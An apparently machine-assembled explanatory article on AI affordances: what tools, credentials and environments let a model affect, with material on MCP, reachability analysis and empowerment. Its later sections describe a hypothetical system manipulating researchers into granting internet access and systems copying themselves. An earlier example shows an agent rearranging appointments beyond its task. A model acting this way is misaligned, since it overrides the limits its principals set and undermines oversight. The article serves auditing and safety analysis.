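# AI affordances: what actions a model can take and how they affect outside systems

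## What is an affordance, and what is one for an AI system?

In AI safety, an affordance is a resource or opportunity that an AI system can use to affect the world. Examples include internet access, a payment tool, a login to a company's calendar, and a person who reads what the system writes and acts on it. A system's action space is the set of all actions it can take with its affordances. A language model that can only write into a chat window has a small action space, but the same model has a very large one if it can use a command line on a company's server. Assessing what harm a system could do therefore requires looking at its surroundings as well as the model.

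The word "affordance" comes from the psychology of perception and reached computing through design. Its meaning differs slightly in each field, and the older senses still appear in writing about AI.

### The idea in psychology and design

The American psychologist James Gibson coined the noun "affordance" in 1966 and set out the theory most fully in a 1979 book. *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of that book, defines the affordances of an environment as what it offers an animal, "either for good or ill". For example, a surface affords sitting if it is horizontal, flat, extended, rigid and knee-high. Measuring a bench's height isn't enough to determine whether it is a seat, because knee-high for a child is not knee-high for an adult. The affordance is a property of the bench and the sitter together, which is why Gibson wrote that it "points both ways, to the environment and to the observer".

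Gibson also held that an affordance does not change with a person's needs. The psychologist Kurt Koffka had argued that a postbox invites posting only when a person has a letter to send. Gibson answered that the postbox affords posting all the time, even to someone with nothing to send, as long as people there write letters and a postal service collects them. The box cannot deliver letters by itself, so what a person can do with it depends on sorting offices and postal workers the sender doesn't see.

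People can get affordances wrong, too. Someone may mistake a closed glass door for an open doorway and walk into it. Many crawling infants will not move onto a sheet of glass laid over a drop, although it would hold them. The blog post *The Theory of Affordances (Gibson, 1979, Chapter 8)* (2026) acknowledges that psychologists still argue about what affordances are and how they work, but the relational core of the idea has lasted.

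Donald Norman brought the word into design with a 1988 book on everyday objects, and designers used it in a narrower sense, for the actions that a user can readily perceive. Norman later blamed himself for the confusion. In *Affordance, Conventions and Design (Part 2)* (Norman, 1999), he explained that he had meant perceived affordances all along, and that real ones can differ from them. For example, a computer with a mouse affords clicking on every pixel of the screen, though most of those clicks achieve nothing. Drawing a button on the screen shows the user where a click is useful, but doesn't change where the user can click. To change the real affordance, the designer would have to do something like lock the mouse button whenever the pointer is outside the drawn button.

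In the same essay, Norman distinguished physical constraints, which make an action impossible, from conventions, which people learn and can ignore. Developers of AI systems face a similar choice. They can give a model a written instruction not to email outsiders, which works more like a convention, or remove every way it could send email, which makes the action impossible.

The sociologist Jenny Davis objected to treating affordances as simply present or absent. In 2015 she wrote on The Society Pages that a student had asked how a wooden privacy fence differs from a rope around a property. Both keep people off, but the fence works as an order and the rope as a request. *Theorizing Affordances* (Davis and Chouinard, 2016) developed this distinction into a scale of six verbs, in which an artefact can request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action. For example, Facebook at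 the time requested a profile picture, which was optional at sign-up, and demanded a choice of gender, which was required.

The verbs are metaphors for how strongly a design influences its users, and that influence varies from person to person. In an interview with Kevin Laddapong, Davis said it depends on what someone knows about a technology's functions, how skilled they are at operating it, and how much social support they have in using it.

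### The definition in AI safety

In most of this literature, a technology offers affordances and a person acts on them. Davis's *'Affordances' for Machine Learning* applies her framework to machine-learning systems in the same way. In 2023, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, published *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*. It puts the AI system in the animal's place, as the one that acts, and treats the computers, networks and people around it as the environment. It defines available affordances as the "environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world" that a system has.

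The paper aims to trace the causes of an AI system's effects, from company governance through training to behaviour, and to identify what an auditor could check at each point. It includes affordances because they are easy to change. A company can greatly expand what a system can affect without retraining it, so one of the paper's main recommendations is to audit proposals to change a system's affordances.

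Sharkey and colleagues name four things that set a system's affordances:

- The extent of its distribution, meaning how many people it interacts with and how far organisations have built it into other systems. Releasing the model's weights to the public is an extreme case.
- Its actuators and interfaces, such as robot arms and code interpreters, together with any scaffolding, software that feeds one model's output into another.
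- Whether it trains on a fixed collection of data or learns while interacting with an environment. In the second case it may have real effects before anyone has deployed it.
- Guardrails, for example a rule that the system must ask a human before it spends money, runs code or goes online.

A chatbot without tools still has an affordance, its reader, because a screen and the person looking at it count as an interface here. In an office example from *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026), the model suggests a list of steps and the user becomes "its hands", opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the email one step at a time. Acting through a reader is slower than using a tool, and less dependable because the reader can decline.

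The AI definition keeps much of Gibson's. An affordance is still something the surroundings offer, for good or ill, and it exists whether or not the system uses it. But Gibson's theory was about perception, and it explained how light reaching the eye carries information about what surfaces are good for. The AI definition has no perceptual part, so an open network connection counts as an affordance even if nothing in the system's input reveals it.

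The more important loss seems to be the link between an affordance and the animal's body. For Gibson, a bench does not afford sitting to an animal that cannot sit. Sharkey and colleagues treat a system's abilities and its affordances as independent, so either can increase while the other stays the same. On that view, internet access is an affordance even for a model too weak to browse. This separation is useful to auditors because a company can cut a network connection in minutes but has no comparably simple way to remove a skill from a trained model. The drawback is that an auditor can learn little about danger from a list of affordances without considering the particular system that has them.

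"Affordance" also has a use in AI policy that has little to do with this one. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) applies Davis and Chouinard's verbs to OpenAI's April 2025 policy on dangerous capabilities. The paper finds that the policy requests evaluation of a small minority of AI risks, demands evaluation of none, and allows the chief executive to override safety recommendations. Here, affordances describe how a policy shapes what executives do, not what actions an AI system can take.

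### Neighbouring terms

Several other words are close in meaning to "affordance", and an example helps to distinguish them. An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it calls tools, receives the results and decides what to do next. Suppose a consultant tells her assistant agent to move Thursday's meeting with two clients to Friday at ten.

A tool is a function the model can ask to have run. This assistant has two, `list_events` and `update_event`, but its affordances can be broader or narrower than that list suggests. With `update_event` the assistant can change an event's time, add a guest or rewrite the description. If the calendar service emails guests about every change, the assistant can send text to strangers by adding them as guests and putting the text in the description, even though it has no email tool. And if the consultant withdraws the assistant's access to her account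 one evening, `update_event` may still be on the list the next morning, but the assistant can't use it to change anything.

The access depends on a credential, which is a key, token or password that makes an outside system accept an action. An outside system is any software, organisation, person or device beyond the model and the software that runs it. Here, the calendar service and the two clients are outside systems. Permission is what the surrounding software will let the assistant do with its access. The consultant's token might cover reading and editing events but not deleting them. It probably covers all her events, since a token for one meeting would be inconvenient to set up.

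Delegation is narrower than permission. It is the job someone has given the system, in this case to move one meeting. Suppose Friday at ten clashes with a dentist's appointment, and the assistant moves the appointment to make room. The calendar service accepts the change because the assistant has permission to make it, but doesn't record that the change went beyond what the consultant asked for.

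Capability is what the system itself is able to do, such as find a free slot, handle time zones and write a valid request. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish kinds of capability by the affordances each assumes, but this section uses the everyday sense. A model may have the access, permission and assignment to schedule the meeting but still put it at the wrong hour because it confuses time zones.

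Finally, propensity is a system's tendency to do one thing rather than another when it can do both. Faced with the dentist's appointment, one model might ask the consultant a question, while another might rearrange her day without telling her. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that usually refused to write harmful content. Users could still get the content with the right trick prompts, so the model was able to write it, and its refusals reflected a propensity.

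These differences matter because each points to a different remedy. Better training might fix the time-zone mistake. A narrower token would have protected the dentist's appointment whatever the model tended to do, and a clearer instruction might also have protected it, though less reliably. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly lists what a system can do and what it is permitted to do as separate influences on its effects, alongside its users and the safeguards around it.

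### How text becomes action

A language model produces text (or, in some models, images and sound) and has no other output. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the company's guide for developers, is blunt about this: "The model never runs anything on its own." The running falls to the harness, the ordinary software around a model that shows it its tools, carries out its calls and returns the results. The consultant's request goes through it like this:

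1. The harness sends the model one long text. It contains the consultant's sentence and, for each tool, a name, a description in plain language and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs the tool takes.
2. The model answers with a structured request where a chatbot would write prose. The request names `list_events` and gives Thursday's date as the input. The model then stops, and a code in its response shows the harness that a tool call is waiting.
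3. The harness checks the request against the schema, attaches the consultant's credential and passes it to the calendar service. Back comes the meeting, with its identifier and its guest list. Nothing outside has changed so far.
4. The harness adds this result to the conversation and sends the whole of it to the model again. The model writes a second request, for `update_event`, with the identifier and the new time.
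5. The harness checks this one too, and perhaps pauses for the consultant's approval. Then it sends the request on. The calendar service verifies the credential, moves the event and emails a notice to every guest.
6. The service's confirmation returns to the model as new text. The model writes that the meeting is now on Friday, requests no further tool, and the loop ends.

Only the fifth step affects people who have not interacted with the assistant. Two clients receive an email, and their own calendars may update automatically. One client may already have a train ticket for Thursday. The consultant can have the assistant move the event back, but this sends both clients a second email without retrieving the first.

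The request that caused these effects contained an identifier and a time but did not mention email. On a calendar with no guests, the same request would have changed only one database record. Gibson's postbox affords posting letters because of the postal system behind it, just as `update_event` affords sending email to clients because of the calendar service and the mail servers behind it. Finding out what an agent can affect requires checking what each outside system does when it receives a call, as well as what the tool's name suggests.

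The model may not know all the effects of using a tool. Anthropic explains that its model Claude receives a tool's schema and results but never the code behind it. If the description of `update_event` doesn't mention that the tool notifies guests, the model can only infer this from its general knowledge of calendars.

Where the code runs also determines who can stop an action. Most tools run on the developer's side, so every call passes through the developer's software first. For a few, including web search and one form of code execution, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers. A single request can then trigger several searches, and the developer usually sees the calls only after they have run.

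Developers can choose whether a tool call waits for human approval before it runs. Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* describes a ready-made component that runs each tool as soon as Claude calls it, and advises developers who want human approval to write their own tool-calling loop. The same model with the same tools may therefore act immediately in one product and wait for approval in another.

### The Model Context Protocol

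Someone has to write the connection between a harness and each outside system. Without a common standard, the maker of every assistant would need a separate connection for every calendar, database and ticketing service. To address this, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024, an open standard for how language models communicate with external systems. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* compares it to USB-C, the plug that fits many devices.

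Model Context Protocol (2025), an earlier version of the specification, divides the software into hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application a person uses, such as the consultant's assistant. A client is a connector inside the host. A server offers a service's tools, so a calendar company can write one server that every compatible assistant can use. Adoption has been quick. By the project's count, its main developer kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month when the July 2026 version was released (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

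A client mainly uses two kinds of message to work with a server's tools. With `tools/list`, it requests the available tools and receives a name, a description and an input schema for each. With `tools/call`, it asks the server to run one of them. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a server to show different tools to different callers, depending on the authorisation each presents, and to change its list over time. An agent's action space can therefore change after its developer ships it. The calendar company could add an event-deletion tool overnight, and the assistant could have it the next time its client requests the list.

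Tools can also carry annotations, which are the server's own descriptions of how the tools behave. Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A read-only label does not by itself prove that a tool only reads data.

Failed calls also come back as text. The specification recommends that clients pass these errors to the model so it can correct its input and try again. In its example, a travel tool rejects a departure date in the past and gives today's date in the error message.

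The MCP specification marks requirements with "MUST" and recommendations with "SHOULD". It requires servers to validate inputs and enforce access controls, but only recommends that a human always be able to deny a call and that the user see a tool's inputs before the call is sent. In Davis and Chouinard's vocabulary, MCP demands access control and requests human oversight. A host that approves every call automatically departs from the recommendation but does not violate the protocol.

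The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol made it easier to ask users for confirmation. A server can now respond to a call by requesting more input, and the client collects the answer and repeats the call with it attached. Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, told the Model Context Protocol project that this would let Supabase's tools check with the user before running a query that would delete data.

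### Code execution and control of a screen

The tools so far each do one kind of thing. A developer who reads the definition of a function that takes a city and returns its weather will have a fair idea of the worst it could do. But the MCP specification also contains an example tool named `execute_sql`, which takes a region and a query. SQL is the standard language for working with databases, and a query can read one row, copy every customer record or delete a whole table. The tool list shows a single entry for all of these actions, and the agent can take any action that SQL can express and its credential allows.

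The software that polices such calls has the same problem. The July 2026 version puts a tool's name in a separate header so that a company's gateway can allow or block calls without opening the message. A gateway that checks only the name handles an `execute_sql` call the same way whether the query reads a row or empties the database.

Code execution expands what an agent can do even further, because the input is now a program. An agent with a shell, the text interface for giving a computer commands, can read and write files, install other software and contact any service the machine can reach, and it can do so a thousand times in one call. If the consultant's assistant had a shell on her laptop, it could move the meeting with a few lines of code that use her saved login. It could also open her contracts folder or send mail from her account. Nobody would need to build a tool for any of these,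 because the assistant could write the program itself.

Code execution expands the range of outside systems an agent can reach and the kinds of change it can make there. Counting possible inputs is a poor way to measure this difference, because the description field of `update_event` also accepts a practically unlimited variety of text, and all of it goes through the calendar service. The environment therefore matters as much as the tool. An agent with a shell in a sealed container, with no network and no credentials, can do a great deal of computation but have very few outside effects.

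Control of a browser or desktop also widens the action space. The harness sends the model a picture of the screen, the model replies with a position to click or text to type, and the harness carries out the action. Norman's remark about pixels applies here. A common screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has 2,073,600 places to click, nearly all of them useless at any given moment. But the useful ones let the model do nearly everything a person could do at that computer, including work in old programs that will never have an MCP server. The model can also use the person's logins. If the browser is already signed in to an online shop, the shop accepts the model's clicks as it would the person's. Norman suspected, in *Affordances and Design*, that nobody knows all the affordances of even everyday objects, and a developer who gives an agent a whole desktop surely doesn't know everything the agent can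 do with it.

Models are also trained to use these broad tools. Anthropic publishes standard definitions for shell, file-editing, desktop and browser tools, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs that used those exact definitions. The company says Claude calls these tools more reliably than it would call a custom tool for the same job.

Broader affordances are harder for the harness to check. The harness can tell what a request to `update_event` will do from the request itself, and a few lines of code can compare the identifier with the meeting the consultant named. To check a shell command, the harness has to work out what a program will do before it runs. A click at position 640, 412 can't be interpreted without the screen, because the same spot may be "Save" on one page and "Pay now" on the next. A rule that the assistant may edit events but not delete them is simple to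 apply to two named functions, but to enforce it on clicks, the software has to recognise the delete button wherever it appears.

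## How do affordances decide which of a model's abilities it can use?

In Sharkey and colleagues' causal framework, a system affects the world through its behaviour, meaning the outputs it actually produces. Behaviour depends on the system's affordances, capabilities and propensities. Capabilities and propensities depend on the algorithms the network has learned, which depend on the data and computing power used to train it.

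On this account, a system can do harm only if it has the ability, the opportunity and the tendency to do so, so removing any one of them prevents the harm. The EU's code of practice for AI developers partly reflects this idea. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code requires developers to examine a model's propensities and affordances, as well as its capabilities, as sources of risk.

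### Three kinds of capability

Whether a model can browse the web depends on what "can" means. It may have the skill but no internet connection, or no connection yet but a way of getting one. Sharkey and colleagues therefore use three terms:

- Contextual capabilities are what a system can do now, with the affordances it has.
- Reachable capabilities are its contextual capabilities plus what it could do with affordances it is able to obtain from where it stands.
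- Absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any set of affordances, including ones it has no way of obtaining.

Each set contains the one before it, so contextual ⊆ reachable ⊆ absolute.

The paper gives an example of each gap. A chatbot in cold storage, with no computer running it, has the absolute capability to chat, but it can't load itself, so chatting is neither a contextual nor a reachable capability. A model that has the skills to use a browser but no internet access has the absolute capability to browse but not the contextual capability. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when the paper came out in 2023, might have failed to add two six-digit numbers by itself. With a browser, it could have opened an online calculator, which made six-digit addition a reachable capability.

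The calculator example also shows that the line between contextual and reachable affordances is blurry. A model with a browser can open a calculator page, and it isn't obvious why doing so counts as obtaining a new affordance rather than using one it already has. The distinction is clearer when the model must first get past a barrier, such as a login.

Giving a system new affordances expands its contextual and reachable capabilities but does not change its absolute capabilities. By contrast, training on a fixed collection of text may greatly increase a model's absolute capabilities, even though during training it can only predict text from that collection.

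Behavioural tests can show that a system has an absolute capability, but Sharkey and colleagues conclude that such tests cannot prove that it lacks one. A system that fails a task might have succeeded with another prompt or a better tool. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) likewise cautions that poor performance doesn't imply a lack of the underlying competence. Researchers might do better by reading a network's internal algorithms directly, but Sharkey and colleagues considered the methods for doing so inadequate at the time.

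### Working out what is reachable

Suppose a company gives an agent three tools: a file reader, web search and the staff chat. The agent runs on the company's network, where anyone with the password can use a fourth tool, the customer database. An employee once saved that password in a setup file.

You can find out what an agent can reach by listing what it has and writing down rules of the form "with these things, it can get that". You then apply every rule whose conditions the agent meets, add the results to the list, and repeat until a round adds nothing new.

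| Round | What the agent gains | What this takes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | File reader, web search, staff chat, network connection | Provided by the company |
| 1 | Database password | File reader |
| 2 | Customer database | Password and network connection |
| 3 | Customers' email addresses | Customer database |
| 4 | Nothing | Emailing customers takes their addresses and a mail account, which the agent lacks |

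At the start, reading the setup file is a contextual capability and querying the database is a reachable one. Emailing the customers is only an absolute capability, because the model could easily write the emails but has no way to send them. If the colleague deletes the password from the file, the agent keeps all three tools but can no longer reach the database.

Security researchers use the same procedure to work out how far an intruder could get into a network. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, 2002) describes each attack as a set of conditions and a set of results. For example, an attack that copies files onto a victim's machine needs a copying program, a shell on the attacking machine, a network connection and a setting that makes the victim's machine trust the attacker's.

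Ammann and colleagues' method is fast because it assumes that an intruder never loses access once gained. An earlier method tracked every state a network could be in. On a case with five machines and eight attacks, it took two hours and produced a graph with 5,948 nodes. Ammann and colleagues' method needed at most 229 nodes to represent the same case.

The assumption that an agent keeps any access it gains is doubtful for AI agents. A database may lock an account after a strange query, and a payment tool can run out of money. Ignoring such losses makes the list of what the agent can reach too long, which is the safer mistake. Missing rules are a bigger problem because they make the list too short. If nobody includes the setup file, for example, the procedure ends at once and the database looks out of reach.

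The rules must also allow for combinations of capabilities. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) discusses graphs in which an arrow from one capability to another means that the first is enough to get the second. Such a graph cannot show that something requires two capabilities together. In the example above, neither the password nor the network connection alone opens the database, so the graph would have no arrow leading to the database.

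*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models a computer system as a table of the rights each user or program has over each object. Commands can add and delete rights, and create and destroy users and files. The paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether someone could ever acquire a particular right, which limits how far this analysis can be automated.

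The procedure in the example always finishes because its list of things to gain is fixed. An agent that can open accounts and start new programs has no fixed list. The proof still doesn't rule out an answer for a particular system. Harrison and colleagues also found an algorithm for a restricted class of systems, though they admitted these were not very realistic.

### Why affordances matter more than the date of release

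According to Sharkey and colleagues, four things determine a system's affordances: its distribution, its interfaces and scaffolding, how it trains, and its guardrails.

How a model is distributed matters partly because users can add their own affordances. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can connect the model to tools the company never considered. Someone who steals the weights can do the same.

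Scaffolding can combine several limited models into a more useful system. In Tree of Thought, one model suggests possible next steps in solving a problem and another rates them. An ordinary program passes text between the two and continues with the most promising steps. In 2023, Sharkey and colleagues thought AI systems were too unreliable to make full use of scaffolding, but expected slightly better ones to gain a great deal from it.

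A system that learns by interacting with an environment needs some affordances even before its release. Guardrails restrict affordances. If an agent must ask a person before going online, browsing is no longer one of its contextual capabilities, but it remains reachable as long as that person might agree.

Earlier frameworks for AI oversight relied heavily on the difference between training and deployment. Sharkey and colleagues argue that this difference matters for risk only because it usually, though imperfectly, reflects a difference in affordances. If a developer gives a model full control of a supercomputing cluster during training, a rule that covers only deployment would miss the risk. They would therefore audit changes in affordances as well as releases.

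The argument is convincing about where risk comes from, but deployment is easier for regulators to work with because it is a recognisable event with a date. Affordances can change whenever a tool provider updates its server or a user connects a new account, and no company could commission an audit for each change. A workable rule would have to specify which changes are large enough to require an audit.

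### Is "any set of affordances" too broad?

Every reachable capability is also an absolute capability. GPT-4 could reach six-digit addition through an online calculator, so six-digit addition was one of its absolute capabilities even though it couldn't do it alone. By the same reasoning, a model that can only forward questions has the absolute capability to do anything a helpful expert could do for it. If the hypothetical affordances are generous enough, nearly every model has nearly every absolute capability, and the term no longer distinguishes weak models from strong ones.

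Everyday claims about ability avoid this problem because they assume ordinary circumstances. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) draws on a distinction from philosophy between generic capabilities, such as "Jian can hit a home run", and specific ones, such as "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch". Contextual capabilities resemble specific ones. Absolute capabilities are less like generic ones than they first appear, because someone who says that Jian can hit home runs is thinking of normal bats and honest pitchers, and wouldn't accept a home run off a bribed pitcher as proof.

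An auditor could narrow the definition in the same way, by stating the affordances in advance. For example, a test can begin to show what a model can do with a browser, a shell, $1,000 and a week, though a user may later supply something that wasn't on the list. Sharkey and colleagues defined the term broadly because they wanted auditors to look for dangers that new tools might create after release. Their definition is a useful reminder that any test covers only some affordances, but it doesn't describe anything an auditor could measure.

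### Where does the system end?

Separating capabilities from affordances requires deciding where the system ends and its surroundings begin. Sharkey and colleagues count the model, system prompts (standing instructions that a developer puts before a user's text) and retrieval databases (collections of documents that the system can search) as parts of the system. Changing the system prompt or the database can therefore change the system's absolute capabilities. For example, a model with no hacking skills may gain some if its system prompt contains the manual for an attack program.

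Scaffolding involves both capabilities and affordances. Prompts shape capabilities when they tell one model how to use another's output, while the program that carries the output between the models is an affordance.

There is good evidence that prompts affect ability. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), agents moved around a small grid described in text. Removing the instruction to reason step by step reduced the agents' measured influence over the grid from 0.19 to 0.01 bits, although the available moves were the same.

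The distinction between absolute and reachable capabilities can separate cases that hardly differ. An attack manual in the system prompt adds to a model's absolute capabilities. If the same manual is on a website the model can open, hacking is a reachable capability because the website is part of the model's surroundings, even though the model reads the same words and learns the same skill.

Adding a tool is also hard to classify, because the harness normally sends the model a description of each tool, so the developer changes the model's input and its affordances in one step. The claim that new affordances leave absolute capabilities unchanged is therefore true only if the model learns nothing from the description that it could use elsewhere.

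Other researchers distinguish capabilities from affordances differently. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), which proposes a way for organisations to govern AI agents, treats an agent's components and design, including its tools, memory and access controls, as affordances. It classes executing code as a capability, whereas Sharkey and colleagues list code interpreters among the things that set affordances. The paper's reason is that what an agent can do is a more complete basis for judging risk than the tools it uses to do it.

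The boundary is thus a convention, which does little harm if an auditor states it and keeps to it. It causes trouble when a company tests a model with one prompt and one database, sells it with others, and assumes the test results still apply.

### Turning small affordances into large ones

Sharkey and colleagues describe a dangerous system whose only contact with the world is a terminal where researchers type to it. Its contextual capabilities are small. But if it is skilled enough at manipulation, its reachable capabilities are large, because it might persuade the researchers to give it internet access. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) raises a similar concern, that advanced future systems could manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more affordances.

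The terminal case is a thought experiment, and the paper reports no data on it. Its outcome depends on the people as well as the model, because the researchers must have the power to connect the system without a colleague or rule preventing it. In the company example, an agent with access to the staff chat could also try to persuade someone to share the password. Whether this works depends on how persuasive the agent is and how the staff respond to such requests.

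An experiment by Song and colleagues supports a weaker version of the claim, in which the obstacle is a login page. They altered a test website for managing an online shop so that agents were no longer logged in automatically. To do its tasks, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and type them in. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, did this in 137 of 182 attempts when it could see its previous step. It failed when it couldn't see that step, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini also failed.

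All these agents worked on the same website, but only one could reach the administration pages. A list of reachable capabilities therefore applies only to a particular model in a particular harness. Because the assigned tasks required logging in, the result is evidence of skill and does not show that the model was seeking power.

If skill can bring new affordances, a model's skill and affordances are not entirely independent. Sharkey and colleagues expect them to become linked in very capable systems, which are more attractive to thieves and may be better able to copy themselves to other computers. They therefore urge caution about building highly capable systems at all, even ones with few affordances.

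### Measuring an action space

The number of tools a system has is a poor measure of how much it can affect, as the `execute_sql` example showed, and counting its possible actions isn't much better. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) points out that different actions may have the same result, and that one action may have different results on different occasions. Their paper *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* explains that an agent with a hundred actions has no control over the world if they all lead to the same outcome.

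They proposed a measure called empowerment, which counts the different outcomes an agent can reliably bring about. Let A be the agent's next n actions, and S what its sensors register afterwards. Empowerment is then

E = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

H(S) is the uncertainty about the outcome, in bits, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains after learning which actions the agent took. The difference, I(A; S), measures how much of the outcome the agent's choices determine. Empowerment is the maximum of I(A; S) over all the ways the agent could distribute its choices among the available actions, so it describes what the agent could do rather than what it tends to do. Engineers use the same formula for the capacity of a telephone line, with the action as the message sent and the outcome as the message received.

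The formula becomes much simpler when every action has exactly one result. Nothing is then uncertain once the actions are known, so H(S | A) is zero. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, show, the maximum comes from making all reachable outcomes equally likely, which gives

E = log₂(number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach).

Suppose one agent has ten tools that all mark the same task as done. It can reach only one outcome, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Another agent has a single tool that sets ten on-off switches in one call. It can reach 2¹⁰ = 1,024 outcomes, so its empowerment is 10 bits. Unreliable tools reduce empowerment. A switch that always works gives 1 bit, but a switch that ends up in the wrong position one time in ten gives only about 0.53 bits.

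Klyubin and colleagues tried the measure on a simulated agent that could stay still or move one square in any of four directions on an endless grid. Over five steps it has 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences of actions, but they lead to only 61 squares, so the score is 5.93 bits. In a maze the score also depends on where the agent stands, even though it has the same five actions everywhere. Over one step it ranges from 2.32 bits in an open spot, where all five actions have different results, to 1 bit in a dead end, where the agent can only stay or go back.

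Empowerment does not count effects that the agent cannot sense. On the endless grid, the agent's five-step empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits near a box it can push, because it can choose where the box ends up as well as where it stands. If the agent cannot sense the box, the score returns to 5.93 bits, although the box still moves. Klyubin and colleagues intended this because, following Gibson, they wanted a measure based only on what an agent does and perceives. For AI safety it is a drawback, because an email that an agent sends without knowing it still reaches someone. Researchers can correct for this by measuring the state of the outside world instead of the agent's sensors, as Song and colleagues do in their definition.

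It is hard to make a measure of empowerment reflect what matters to a person. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, compared two ways a robot might assist a person who has one of four goals and three steps to act. The first gives the person a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals. At each step they can flip one switch or do nothing, so there are 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The second lets the person achieve any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none, which makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore choose the switches.

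The same flaw affects any attempt to rate an agent's danger in bits. A button that empties a company's bank account adds at most 1 bit, while a tool for changing the colours in a slideshow may add dozens. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues contrast empowerment with a measure of how likely the person would be to achieve each goal on a list if they tried. An auditor could do something similar with a list of harms, but someone would have to write the list, and empowerment was meant to avoid that kind of judgement.

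Song and colleagues developed a method for estimating the empowerment of language-model agents from records of their actions. The method compares how well a trained network predicts later states with and without the agent's action as input. Because the estimate is based on actions the agent took, it reflects the agent's skill and habits as well as its affordances. In the altered shop website, the estimate averaged 0.268 bits when an agent typed valid login details and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. True empowerment is never negative, so the second figure is an artefact of the approximation. Still, the method identified when the agent gained access, although no one had specified that logins were important.

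The estimate was less reliable in a simulated customer-service job that all the tested models did badly. Smaller models received higher estimates there because they made up invalid tool calls and got a variety of error messages back. Song and colleagues also note that empowerment doesn't capture indirect influence over what other agents believe and decide, which is how the system at the terminal would get its internet access.

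## How does an AI system work out which actions are open to it?

A system can have an affordance without any information about it. The consultant's assistant can email guests by editing a calendar event, even if it has no information that the calendar service notifies them. A system can also try to use an affordance it doesn't have, for example by requesting a tool that isn't on its list. The actions a system treats as available are its believed affordances, and there may be fewer or more of them than real ones. In Gibson's examples, the infants who avoided the glass missed a real affordance, and the person who walked into the glass door assumed one that didn't exist. For an AI system, "belief" here means only the assumptions implicit in its plans and tool calls.

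### Affordances in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions, and researchers in this field have defined affordances exactly. *What can I do here?* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) starts from the field's standard model, a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities P(·|s, a) of the states that may follow action a in state s. The model normally allows every action in every state, including walking into a wall.

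To narrow the choice, they give each action an intent, I_a(s). This is the result the action is supposed to have in state s, again as probabilities of next states. The pair (s, a) is an affordance if

d(I_a(s), P(·|s, a)) ≤ ε,

where ε is a tolerance and d is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of probabilities. It ranges from 0, when the real result matches the intent exactly, to 1.

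Suppose a robot on a grid has a "move left" action that fails 20% of the time, leaving the robot where it was. The intended result is that the robot moves one square left with probability 1. It actually does so with probability 0.8 and stays put with probability 0.2, so d = ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2, and moving left is an affordance at any tolerance of 0.2 or more. When the robot is against the left-hand wall, the action always fails, so d = 1 and moving left is not an affordance at any tolerance below 1.

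This definition doesn't depend on rewards or, as with Gibson's postbox, on present needs. In the paper's example, a coffee machine affords making coffee even to someone who is about to go to bed. Unlike Sharkey and colleagues' definition, this one depends on the actor's abilities, because an action counts only if the particular system taking it would achieve the intended result.

The main benefit of considering only affordances is faster planning. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) explains why the gain can be large. If only one sequence of L actions solves a task, blind search among n actions takes about n^L attempts, while search among k affordances takes about k^L. With six steps, cutting 20 actions to 5 reduces 64 million attempts to 15,625. The 2020 paper, which tested grids of increasing size, also reports a clear saving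 in planning time, mostly on grids larger than 15 squares across.

The cost is error, which the 2020 paper bounds in two ways. First, suppose a system plans as if every action had exactly its intended result. Compared with the best possible plan, it loses at most

2εγR_max / (1 − γ)².

Here R_max is the largest reward for one step, and γ, a number below 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. In this bound, ε is the largest mismatch between intent and reality anywhere, without the halving. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.9, the largest possible total reward is 10. A mismatch of 0.01 reduces the total by at most 1.8, but at 0.06 the bound exceeds 10 and so is uninformative.

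The second bound is for a system that learns from data what its actions do, but only for the pairs in its affordance set. With probability at least 1 − δ, its loss is at most

(2R_max / (1 − γ)²) × (2γε + √(log(2|AF||Π|/δ) / 2n)),

where n is the amount of data, |AF| the number of pairs in the set and |Π| the number of strategies that could be best given that set. A smaller set leaves less to learn, which helps when data is scarce, but may exclude good actions. Khetarpal and colleagues saw this trade-off on a 19-by-19 grid. With 25 to 200 recorded runs, a set of intermediate size gave the smallest loss, and with more data larger sets did better.

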